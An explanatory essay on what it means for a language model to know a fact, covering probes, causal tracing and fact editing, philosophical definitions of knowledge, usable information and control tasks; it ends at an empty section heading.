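# What it means for a language model to know something: representation, use and systematic reasoning

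## What is being asked when we ask whether a language model knows a fact?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", any recent model will continue with "Paris", and people naturally say that the model knows where the Eiffel Tower is. Researchers also write about the knowledge that models contain or encode, and about the gaps in it, but they seldom explain what they mean by "knowledge", as Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) complain in *Defining Knowledge*. One common working standard goes back to Fabio Petroni and colleagues, who in 2019 counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __".

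"The model knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" can mean two different things. It can mean that the model contains a record of the tower's city, which counts as knowledge because it helps the model perform some task. It can also mean that the model as a whole knows the fact as a person would, which requires using the fact wherever it matters and reasoning from it consistently. Evidence that settles the question in one sense may not settle it in the other.

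### How a model arrives at "Paris"

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). To produce a paragraph, the program picks a likely next token, appends it, and runs again on the longer sequence.

The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers, the parameters. During training the program predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the error. After training they stay the same for every input. Whatever the model picked up about the Eiffel Tower must lie in them, because nothing else survives from training. For a chatbot, developers later train the model further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, to favour helpful and honest replies. Millière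 and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against inferring from the training objective that such a system only predicts tokens. They call this the redescription fallacy. It ignores the later training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. The objective alone therefore does not show that models know nothing, and the answer depends on what goes on in the trained model.

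While it processes a text, the model computes a second kind of number. Each token begins as a list of numbers that reflects only the token and its position. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer revises it. The list at a given layer and position is a hidden state. Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), picture the hidden states as a grid, with positions in the text along one side and layers along the other. They write each step as

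h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l. The term a(i, l) comes from attention, a mechanism that brings in information from other positions, here the token's own and earlier ones. The term m(i, l) comes from a small network that works on one position at a time. Attention is what allows the hidden state at the end of "is in the city of" to reflect that the sentence concerns the Eiffel Tower and not the Colosseum. The model reads its prediction off the hidden state in the last layer at the last position.

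A claim that a model "has" a fact could be about its parameters, which exist regardless of the input, or about its hidden states, which exist only while the model processes a particular text.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers can't identify a city by looking at the several thousand numbers in a hidden state, so they train a probe, a small separate predictor of some property from the hidden states. For example, a researcher might feed the model sentences about many landmarks, save the hidden state at the end of each landmark's name, and label it with the right city. She then fits the probe to these pairs. The probe is often linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each candidate city and picks the city with the highest total. Finally, she tests it on landmarks she left out of the fitting, including the Eiffel Tower. If the probe picks Paris for the Eiffel Tower,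 the city is decodable from the hidden state.

Calling information "decodable" is a deliberately modest claim. Millière and Buckner describe probing as merely correlational. A successful probe is evidence that the information is present, but the model may not use it to produce its answer.

To find out about use, researchers intervene. They change a hidden state or a parameter on purpose and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Meng and colleagues trace a fact through the grid by running the same sentence three times. In the clean run the model processes the sentence normally. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the numbers for "Eiffel Tower", so that the model loses track of which building the sentence is about and the probability of "Paris" drops. In the restored run they corrupt the name again but put back a single hidden state from the clean run. The indirect effect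 of that hidden state is

(probability of "Paris" in the restored run) − (probability of "Paris" in the corrupted run)

and a large value suggests that the fact reaches the answer by way of that state.

The same group also intervenes on parameters. They treat one of the small networks inside a layer as a lookup table, in which a key stands for the subject and a value for what the model recalls about it, and they overwrite one entry. Their best-known edit was meant to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Judging such an edit requires deciding what would count as success. Meng and colleagues write that "Knowing differs from saying" and propose two marks of the difference, specificity and generalization. Specificity means that the edit should not move every other tourist attraction to Rome. Generalization means that the change should hold under new wordings and in new contexts, so that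 a question about how to visit the tower gets directions to Rome. A model that had only learned to repeat one sentence would fail on generalization.

### Knowing that and knowing how

Answering the travel question takes more than a stored sentence. Philosophers have long drawn a relevant distinction between knowledge-that, such as knowing that Turin is in Italy, and knowledge-how, such as knowing how to play the piano. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that these are different in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates the point with a learner who watches a swimmer while an instructor correctly tells her that this is a way she could swim too. She believes the instructor and so has a correct answer to the question "How could I swim?", but she still can't swim. Ryle's opponents, the intellectualists, reply that knowing how is still knowing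 a truth, but grasping it in a distinctively practical way, and the dispute remains unresolved.

Knowing where the Eiffel Tower stands is knowledge-that, but using this knowledge may also require knowledge-how. Ryle borrowed from Lewis Carroll the case of a student who accepts the premises of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts that too and still does not draw the conclusion, and adding more truths will not help him. Ryle took this to mean that knowing a rule of inference is an ability. If Ryle was right, a model could have the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that visitors to a building must travel to its city, yet be unable to combine them when somebody asks which train to take.

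Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, go further than Ryle and deny that knowing-that and knowing-how are two kinds of knowledge. For them, knowing that P is knowing how to represent the fact, ground that representation in the fact, keep traces of it, and guide action by it when needed, together with the exercise of that know-how. Their argument draws on neuroscience and concerns ordinary empirical knowledge in animals. If it were extended to language models, being able to guide action by a fact would be part of knowing it, whereas most philosophers would treat that ability as a sign of knowledge.

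### Five definitions of knowledge, adapted to models

The philosophical literature on knowledge-that mostly starts from the formula that a person knows that p if p is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), few epistemologists now think the formula sufficient, and no replacement has won wide acceptance. The problem is that a justified belief can be true by luck. In an example from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, around the year 770, thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water, but when they reach the spot they find water under a rock. Their belief was true and they had good grounds for it, yet it seems wrong to say that they knew. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963.

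Fierro and colleagues took five accounts from this literature and rewrote each as a condition on a model M and a statement p.

**True belief.** This definition follows Crispin Sartwell, who holds that knowledge is true belief, on a demanding view of belief. In the basic sense, a model M believes a proposition p if it gives p high confidence relative to the alternatives. Raw probability is not enough, because models give fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence. In the demanding sense, M must also believe everything that follows logically from p and nothing that implies p is false. M knows p if p is true and M believes it in this demanding sense. Read literally, this definition also rules out people knowing the axioms of arithmetic, because the axioms have consequences that nobody has thought of and so nobody believes.

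Under the **justified true belief** definition, M knows p if p is true, M believes it in the basic sense, and the belief has an intelligible justification. The justification might be a rationale that M produces or a link back to a training document that states p. Fierro and colleagues attribute this definition to Robert Nozick, which is a little misleading because Nozick is known for defending a different condition, sensitivity, which requires that the person would not believe p if p were false.

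Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as a basic state that cannot be broken down into belief plus other ingredients, and he holds that belief is better explained in terms of knowledge than the other way round. Fierro and colleagues translate this view for language models as the condition that M knows p if its "knowledge bank" includes p. The translation loses much of Williamson's view, including his requirement that p be true, and on its loosest interpretation a model knows whatever it outputs. Fierro and colleagues recommend against using it.

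Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief that comes from acts of intellectual virtue, in which someone aims at the truth and reaches it because of that aim. On this view, a model knows a claim if the claim is true, the model believes it, and the model is motivated to believe it only by truthfulness. It is hard to say what this means for a program. One suggestion is to look inside the model for the difference between a mechanism that recalls a fact and one that guesses from surface cues. A model that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris because most famous towers in its training text are French would be right by luck.

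**Predictive success.** Fierro and colleagues take from J. L. Austin the idea that knowledge is belief that proves successful over time. A model M knows a statement p if M probably believes p and probably believes its relevant consequences, where these are true. This is looser than the true-belief definition because only relevant consequences count and a high enough success rate (they mention 95%) is sufficient.

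They illustrate the differences with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model affirmed the statement. It also answered that platypuses have fur, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the true-belief definition. It meets the justified-true-belief definition because, when asked for an explanation, it gave correct steps, including that a few mammals do lay eggs. It also meets the predictive-success definition, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right. Failing the model on true belief seems harsh, because many people who know what a platypus is would agree that mammals do not lay eggs, meaning it as a rule with exceptions. Anyone who tests a model for consistency has to decide how literally to take its answers.

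### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people about informal versions of the definitions, recruiting them through mailing lists and personal contacts. Of the respondents, 50.4% described themselves as philosophers and 36.2% as computer scientists. They read a story in which a scientist establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated statements about what it means to know this, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" a rating of 1 or 2.

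| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 33.9% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Basic state | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive success | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The low marks for predictive success are awkward for the field because Fierro and colleagues consider that definition the closest to how researchers test models. They suspect that the low marks were partly due to their wording, since the statement used the word "useful" and some respondents may have thought that knowledge had to serve a practical goal. The statement about true belief left out Sartwell's requirement to believe the consequences, so the philosophers who rejected it were rejecting a weaker view than his.

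In the same survey, only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, but the question was broad enough to include animals. When asked whether language models have knowledge now, in practice, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. More people in both groups said that models could have knowledge in theory. Among the philosophers, 24% said yes and 33% said no, and among the computer scientists, 55% said yes and 21% said no.

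Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two professions disagree about models because they hold slightly different definitions of knowledge. This can explain only part of the disagreement, because the two groups favored the virtue definition about equally, yet the computer scientists were three times as likely to say that models know things. The computer scientists may have had a different view of what the models do, since most of them reported a better understanding of language models than the philosophers did. The groups were small, roughly 53 and 38 people, and their answers about what models know now referred to the models of 2024.

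### The tool reading and the agent reading

In ordinary speech, people use more than one standard for what counts as knowing something. The philosopher John Hawthorne pointed out that if a teacher asks how many of her students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the answer seems to be the number who say "Vienna", whatever their reasons. Some epistemologists accept this as a lightweight sense of "know" that requires only true belief. Most of them think there is also a stronger sense, and that epistemology is about the stronger one.

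With language models, we must also decide what kind of thing is supposed to do the knowing. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) ask whether these models are like agents or like databases. A database is a tool for storing information. It has no aim of its own to hold only true or consistent entries, so if two entries contradict each other, the people who built it are at fault. An agent that aims at the truth, by contrast, is responsible for its own contradictions. Hase and colleagues find it hard to regard current chatbots as mere databases, since developers train them to some extent for truthfulness and consistency. But they think nobody knows how far this training has made chatbots aim at truth.

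On the tool reading, an internal representation counts as knowledge to the extent that the model, or someone studying it, can use it for some task. This knowledge, which philosophers sometimes call instrumental, comes in degrees and depends on the task: a record of the city might be very useful for completing sentences but useless for planning a journey. On the agent reading, the model itself knows a fact only if it uses the fact wherever it is relevant and reasons from it consistently. This standard fits best with the view that models have beliefs, which is disputed.

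Take the Eiffel Tower again. Before granting that a model knows it to be in Paris, one might ask for any of the following.

- **A probe that recovers the city.** On the tool reading this is a promising start, because a representation that someone can read is one that someone might use. On the agent reading it counts for very little by itself.
- **An answer that depends on the stored fact.** If researchers alter the record of the city, inside the hidden states or the parameters, the model's answer should change to match. This makes a much stronger case on the tool reading, since the representation is then doing work in the model. It matters on the agent reading too, because an agent's answers should come from what it knows and not from an accident of phrasing.
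- **Correct answers to reworded and reversed questions.** "Where would I find the Eiffel Tower?" is a rewording. "Which famous iron tower stands in Paris?" runs the fact backwards, from the city to the landmark. Somebody who holds the agent reading will expect success on both. On the tool reading, a failure on the reversed question shows only that the representation is useless for that task.
- **Correct travel advice that presupposes the fact.** A user writes that she lands in Rome at noon and would like to go up the Eiffel Tower before dinner. She has not asked where the tower is. A model that knows, in the agent sense, should see the problem and mention it.

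The two readings can lead to different conclusions about the same model. A probe might find "Paris" in the model's hidden states, and editing that record might change how the model completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower's location. Yet the same model might plan an afternoon at the tower and dinner nearby for a traveller in Rome, without mentioning that the tower is in another city. On the tool reading, the model contains knowledge of where the tower is, at least for the purpose of completing sentences. On the agent reading, it does not know where the tower is, or knows it at best very imperfectly. These conclusions are compatible because the first is about an internal state and the second is about the model as a whole.

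The opposite case is less clear-cut. A model might answer every question correctly, including the traveller's, while researchers search its hidden states and find no record of the city. By the agent standard, its behaviour would be strong evidence that it knows the fact. A defender of the tool reading could not identify a particular representation, but a failed search is weak evidence that none exists.

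It is harder to say how much failure the agent reading allows. People who know where the Eiffel Tower is sometimes book the wrong hotel, and we blame haste or tiredness rather than conclude that they never knew. Anyone who applies the agent reading to a language model needs to say which lapses to excuse in the same way, and it isn't obvious what would correspond to tiredness in a model.

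## What does it mean to treat a model's representations as tools?

The practice of treating representations as tools grew out of engineering. Labelled examples, such as sentences in which a linguist has marked every noun and verb, are expensive, while raw text is nearly free. Engineers therefore trained networks to predict words in raw text, then fed the numbers those networks computed into a small classifier for another job, such as marking nouns and verbs. They called the other job a downstream task and the approach representation learning. They considered a representation good if the classifier made few mistakes with it, so they didn't have to decide what the numbers meant.

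Researchers used the same setup to find out what information the numbers held. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) traces this work to studies from 2015 that recovered part of speech, gender and tense from word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. A year later, three groups independently trained linear probes on the middle layers of deep networks. Two groups worked on language, while Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio worked on images and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. Scores on a wide range of language tasks later rose with the arrival of ELMo and BERT, networks whose numbers for a word also reflect the sentence around it.

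After that success, researchers' vocabulary changed. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020), researchers usually conclude from a probe's good performance that the representations encode knowledge related to the task. A good score is enough for an engineer who only wants to mark nouns accurately, but anyone who wants to say that the network knows about nouns has to explain what the score measures. The obvious explanation, that the hidden state contains the information, is wrong if taken literally.

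### Why "contains the information" sets no standard

Claude Shannon's information theory, from 1948, measures uncertainty in bits. If a property T takes the value t with probability p(t), its entropy is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A city drawn evenly from sixteen has an entropy of 4 bits. The mutual information between T and some other quantity R is the amount by which seeing R reduces the uncertainty:

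I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that no calculation can increase this amount. For any function f,

I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

Once training has fixed the parameters, a hidden state is a function of the input text, so it contains no more information about any property than the text does.

Pimentel and colleagues add that BERT's hidden states hold no less, either. There are so many possible lists of real numbers, and so few sentences by comparison, that two different sentences will practically never produce the same list (they set aside the rounding that computers do). So an ideal reader could work back from the hidden states to the sentence. Write S for the sentence, BERT(S) for its hidden states and BERT⁻¹ for the step back. Applying the inequality twice gives

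I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The two ends are equal, so everything in between is equal too. They headed this part of their paper "You Know Nothing, BERT".

The result is even stranger for facts than for grammar. A landmark's name determines its city, so the words "Eiffel Tower" already carry all 4 bits about the city. The hidden state of an untrained network with random parameters also carries them, provided it is different for each landmark. This is because Shannon's measure uses the true probabilities, as if the reader already had a complete table of landmarks and their cities.

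Pimentel and colleagues at first argued, against custom, that researchers should always use the strongest probe they can train, because a probe's average loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Their own measurements then showed that even strong probes can fall short of the ideal reader. In English, a word's part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits. Probes left 0.23 bits of uncertainty when given BERT's hidden state and 0.39 when given fastText, which assigns each word the same list of numbers in every context. In Basque, the figures were 0.36 for BERT and 0.29 for fastText. BERT's state determines the word, and the word determines the fastText list, so BERT's state must contain at least as much information about part of speech as the list does. The Basque probe for BERT, trained on a limited sample, therefore missed some of the information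 in BERT's state.

They concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network, and urged the field to study ease of extraction instead. They did not define ease of extraction, though they noted that another group might have.

### Usable information

The other group was Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, who begin with an intercepted message in cipher. In Shannon's sense the message is full of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would break the cipher. To anybody with ordinary means it is useless. So they replace the ideal reader with a restricted class of readers, V, which might be all linear probes. A reader looks at X and assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. Its loss on one case is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, which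 is close to zero for a confident right answer and very large for a confident wrong one. Then:

- H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that readers in V can reach when they see X.
- H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average loss they can reach when they see nothing.
- The usable information is I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

The class V must include readers that ignore X, so usable information is never negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that it can be negative in a single case. For example, a sentence about the half-size Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas might push a reader towards predicting Paris, making its prediction worse than if it had seen nothing. If V includes every possible reader, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

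A small example shows how far the two quantities can differ. Suppose that a hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b, each set to 0 or 1 by a separate toss of a fair coin. The property y is the exclusive-or of a and b, meaning it is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| a | b | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The state determines y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe computes a score, w₁a + w₂b + c, and converts it to a probability that y is 1. A score of zero gives a probability of one half, and the further the score is from zero, the more confident the prediction. The probe needs positive scores for (0,1) and (1,0) and negative scores for (0,0) and (1,1). But both pairs of scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so the probe can't improve its total score on one pair without worsening it on the other. A confident mistake raises the loss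 more than an equally confident success lowers it, so the probe does best by setting w₁, w₂ and c to zero and always answering fifty-fifty. Its loss is then 1 bit, the same as without the state, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0.

If the next layer adds a third number, the product ab, a linear probe can bring its loss as close to zero as we like, because y = a + b − 2ab. The usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, even though the layer received no new input. Xu and colleagues describe this as creating usable information by computation. Their measure violates the data-processing inequality, which still holds for Shannon information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing adds no information here and only makes existing information easier to use.

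Published probing results can depend on whether the researcher measured accuracy or loss. A probe that must give yes-or-no answers can apply the rule "y is 1 unless both numbers are 0", which is linear and right in three cases out of four. Its accuracy would be 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, but a researcher who measured loss would see no improvement over guessing.

The notion of usable information also gives a sensible answer about the Eiffel Tower. An untrained network's hidden state identifies the tower, but a reader needs its own table of landmarks and cities to get from that state to Paris. In a trained network, the parameters can supply the association, and the hidden state can then encode the city in a form that a simple reader can decode, even for landmarks the reader wasn't trained on. If we treat representations as tools, this contribution from the parameters is what the model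 knows.

The drawback is that a state no longer holds a single amount of information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) emphasizes that the amount depends on the reader as well as the representation. If the readers are too powerful, the bare text counts as knowledge, and if they are too weak, almost nothing does. I_V by itself doesn't determine how powerful the readers should be. That seems acceptable for a theory of tools, because a tool's usefulness depends on who is using it, but anyone who makes a claim about how much a state holds has to say which readers they have in mind.

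### Did the probe do the work?

Even with a fixed class of readers, a probe trained on labelled examples may learn the task from them instead of finding the answer in the hidden state. Hewitt and Liang prefer to call probes craftspeople rather than thermometers, because the result depends on what the probe can learn as well as on what the hidden state contains.

They propose a check called a control task. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, they randomly assign each word in the vocabulary a tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so every "dog" might get tag 17. They then train the same kind of probe to predict these random tags from the same hidden states. Since no rule connects words to tags, the probe can succeed only by memorizing. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

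Suppose a researcher collects 5,000 sentences that mention 200 landmarks in ten cities. She trains two probes to predict each landmark's city from the model's hidden states, using most of the sentences for training and the rest for testing. A large nonlinear probe is right 96% of the time and a linear one 93%. She then assigns each landmark a random city, so that the Eiffel Tower is labeled Cairo in every sentence, and retrains both probes from scratch on the same hidden states. The large probe now scores 90% and the linear probe 25%, so their selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 6 points for the large probe and 68 for the linear one. The large probe can learn nearly any assignment of landmarks to cities, so its 96% is poor evidence about the model. The linear probe learned the true assignment much better than the random one, most likely because the hidden states already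 grouped landmarks by city.

Hewitt and Liang's real results for English show the same pattern, though less clearly. "Nonlinear" in the table means a small network that has one hidden layer with the stated number of units.

| Probe and hidden states | Tagging accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear (1,000 units), first layer | 97.3 | 4.5 |
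| Nonlinear (10 units), first layer | 97.2 | 16.6 |
| Linear, ELMo's second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |
| Linear, layers above the word level untrained | 96.3 | 20.6 |

The first three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large nonlinear one also reached 92.8% on random tags. The last row shows why probe accuracy shouldn't be equated with knowledge. A network whose context-sensitive layers had never been trained came within a point of ELMo's accuracy, largely because most English words nearly always have the same part of speech and the word itself was easy to recover. Selectivity also complicates the comparison between ELMo's two trained layers. The probe is slightly more accurate on the first layer but may be relying on word identity there, and Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

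Researchers soon applied the method to geography. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the right answers ten times, trains a control probe on each shuffle, and reports how much of the control's error the real probe removes:

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task ÷ error on the control task)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than its control scores 0. The measure compares two probes, although the title is about knowing.

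Control tasks remain in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written-out reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, their average lead was about 0.26 in a Qwen model and 0.28 in a Llama model.

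Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need a baseline, but they object to this one. They see no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it, and they think selectivity is wrong to penalize memorization, since people memorize much of their language too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different problem. Its probe uses a prompt to get the tag from the model, with no separate classifier, and it scored 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity would rank it the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests ranked it the most selective. The paper concludes that success on random labels is not necessarily the probe's own doing, because hidden states carry the word identities needed to memorize them.

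For facts about landmarks, a simpler safeguard is to test the probe on landmarks left out of its training, since it can't have memorized the answers. The probe could still use other shortcuts, such as predicting Paris for "Sacré-Cœur" because the name is French, even if the hidden state holds nothing about that particular church.

A probe can have high selectivity and still rely on a shortcut of this kind, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in treating a high value as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) warn that a probe for grammatical category may be detecting word identity, which is closely correlated with it. They instead predict the hidden state from a list of known features, then remove one feature at a time to see how much worse the prediction gets. If removing grammatical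 category makes no difference while word identity is still on the list, the category added nothing that the remaining features didn't already provide. They also point out that decoding scores for different properties are not on the same scale. In one speech model, a probe recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these scores don't show which of the two shapes the hidden states more.

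### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L.A. Paul reached a similar idea by starting instead with what a model can do. In *From task structures to world models* (2023), they grant language models instrumental knowledge, which they define as knowledge of true propositions that a system has by virtue of its abilities. The system must respond successfully to a suitably wide range of prompts, and they suggest that it does so by inferring which task the text poses. For example, a paragraph on the internet that begins "TL;DR" usually summarizes what came before, so detecting that the task is to summarize can help a network predict the next words.

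They contrast instrumental knowledge with worldly knowledge, which they take to be the ordinary human kind. A person who knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball draws on a world model, a mental structure whose parts stand in the same relations as the objects and forces they represent. She can use this model to imagine how the scene would unfold. Instrumental knowledge might require much less. Their example is machine translation, which improved through statistics on how phrases correspond across languages, without a shared model of the physical world.

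To tell the two apart, they changed the words of a question and kept the physics. They asked GPT-4, then the leading model, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly in all ten runs. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it answered wrongly in eight out of ten. They present the result only as an illustration, and ten runs of two prompts on a 2023 model are weak evidence. But one would expect these errors from a system that compares how plausible the phrases sound, and not from one that pictures the objects.

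Yildirim and Paul think the gap could be bridged. Training fits a huge body of text into far fewer parameters than memorizing it would take, and one efficient way to compress descriptions of the world is to recover the structure that produced them. Their best evidence comes from a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could decode the contents of all 64 squares from the model's hidden states, and when they altered the board recorded there, the model's predicted moves changed to fit. Othello is an easy case, however, because the model had over a million training examples of a tiny world in which each square has its own token. For colours, which language models learn about only from ordinary text, Yildirim and Paul cite a correlation of roughly 0.2 between a model's colour similarities and those that people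 perceive.

They expect language models to compromise between detail and computation, because world models take a lot of computation to run and a rough one is often enough. For example, you can predict whether a spilled drink will run left or right without calculating its exact path. A language model will therefore tend to have as much worldly knowledge as the common tasks in its training rewarded, and to make errors on questions that need finer detail.

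Paul has since developed a taxonomy of knowledge that runs from worms to language models. A standard based on ability suits this range because it has no obvious lower limit. A worm that reliably crawls towards food is good at a task, whether or not it has an internal map of where the food is.

A person can have worldly knowledge without quite meeting the agent reading's requirements. She might have an excellent mental model of falling objects but forget to use it when stacking boxes. She would still have worldly knowledge of the physics, but a strict defender of the agent reading would count the lapse against her.

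### Can a tool know anything?

In a short 2024 reply, *LLMs don't know anything*, the philosophers Goddu, Noë and Thompson rejected the proposal. They argue that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. People know things with the help of maps and abacuses, and the three philosophers see a language model as another such tool, which performs our tasks, has none of its own, and gives answers that are true and relevant only by our standards.

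A defender of the tool reading can accept most of this. If "the model contains knowledge of where the tower is" means what "the map contains knowledge of the way home" means, neither implies that there is a knower inside. The objection is a bigger problem for Yildirim and Paul, who ascribe knowledge to the model as a whole because of its abilities. They could answer that a language model, unlike a map, can respond to a new question. Goddu and colleagues would presumably reply that a more versatile instrument is still an instrument. The disagreement would then be about what it takes to be an agent, which evidence about hidden states will not settle.

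Their second argument is that prediction, however much it improves, never becomes an understanding of what it is to make something happen, which people acquire by acting. Somebody who watches lights on a wall repeatedly go green, yellow, red can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing them, or what would make them stop. They add that "instrumental" is a poor choice of word, because psychologists already use it for what animals learn about the effects of their own actions.

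This looks too strong as a claim about every possible predictor. The person watching the wall sees only lights, but text is full of reports of people intervening, such as what happened when they cut the power or changed the dose. A system that correctly predicted the outcomes of unfamiliar interventions would have something that the watcher lacks. The argument also fits chatbots less well than networks trained on prediction alone, because reinforcement learning adjusts a chatbot according to how its own replies are rated. This at least resembles the psychologists' arrangement of action and outcome. Goddu and colleagues can still say that the developers chose the rewards for their own purposes. That supports their view that models are not agents, but it is a separate argument from the one about prediction.

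### Useful to whom?

A map has only outside users, but a hidden state is used both by researchers, who train probes on it, and by the later layers of the same network. Pimentel and colleagues touch on this when they suggest that simple probes might reveal whether information is in a form that "downstream consumers" can exploit. In representation learning the consumer was a new classifier that an engineer attached, whereas in a working language model it is the rest of the model, which is already trained and does not adapt to a researcher's labels.

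A model's later layers may be able to use a state that a probe can't. In the exclusive-or example, a linear probe fails to find the answer, but a later layer that multiplies a by b could use it. A probe can also pick up information that the later layers don't use. Shen and colleagues mention the case of a company worried about whether its speech model stores speakers' identities. If a stranger could train a probe to recover the speaker, privacy is at risk even if the model never uses that information.

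Some claims about a model's knowledge depend on what researchers can extract from its representations, and others on how the model uses them, but the people making these claims often don't say which they mean. Researchers who credit a model with knowledge that its answers don't show usually rely on a probe they trained themselves. Philosophers who want more than correlation before they call a state a representation tend to ask what the system does with it. If a probe recovers "Paris" from the hidden state at "Eiffel Tower", the state is a useful tool for the researcher. Whether it is also a tool for the model depends on what the later layers do with it when someone asks for directions to the tower.

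## When does an internal state represent a fact, rather than merely carry information about it?

An untrained network's hidden state for "Eiffel Tower" can carry all the information needed to identify the city, but nobody would say that it knows where the tower is. Alex Flint encountered the same difficulty in *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a series of posts about physical systems in general. He imagines a computer with a camera, shut inside a shipping container, which searches for an object and stores its position in memory. Over many repetitions with the object in different places, the state of the memory would vary with the object's position, so the mutual information between the two would be high. But the light that reaches the camera also falls on the computer's case, where it disturbs electrons and chemical bonds in a pattern that depends on the object's position too, so if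 mutual information measured knowledge, the case would know as much as the computer.

Another of Flint's examples avoids the objection that these traces are too faint for any ordinary measurement to pick up. A simple go-kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, turns a little and carries on. If it is fitted with a hard drive that records everything its sensors detect, the drive will hold more information about the track than a smarter go-kart that watches the road and plans its turns, but the simple go-kart doesn't use the recording to steer.

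In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Flint therefore tries to define knowledge by its effect on action. He freezes the world just as a go-kart enters a right turn, swaps in a left turn, and compares the go-kart's performance with how it would have done if it had approached the left turn normally. The planning go-kart does worse after the swap because it has already committed to going right. The go-kart that bumps into walls does equally well in both cases, whether or not it has a hard drive. The size of the drop in performance measures how much the go-kart knew about the turn.

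Flint then gives a counterexample to his own test. A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depends on the map, so it doesn't count as knowledge under the test, although anyone who had boarded the ship could have seen an accurate map being drawn. Charlie Steiner suggested in a comment that we count the map as knowledge because we expect maps to be legible to somebody nearby. This would explain why the map seems different from the go-kart's recording, even though neither affected anything. A sailor could use the map at once, whereas the sensor data would take a lot of work to interpret. If Steiner is right, we can't tell whether an object holds knowledge without knowing who might read it.

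### Harding's three criteria

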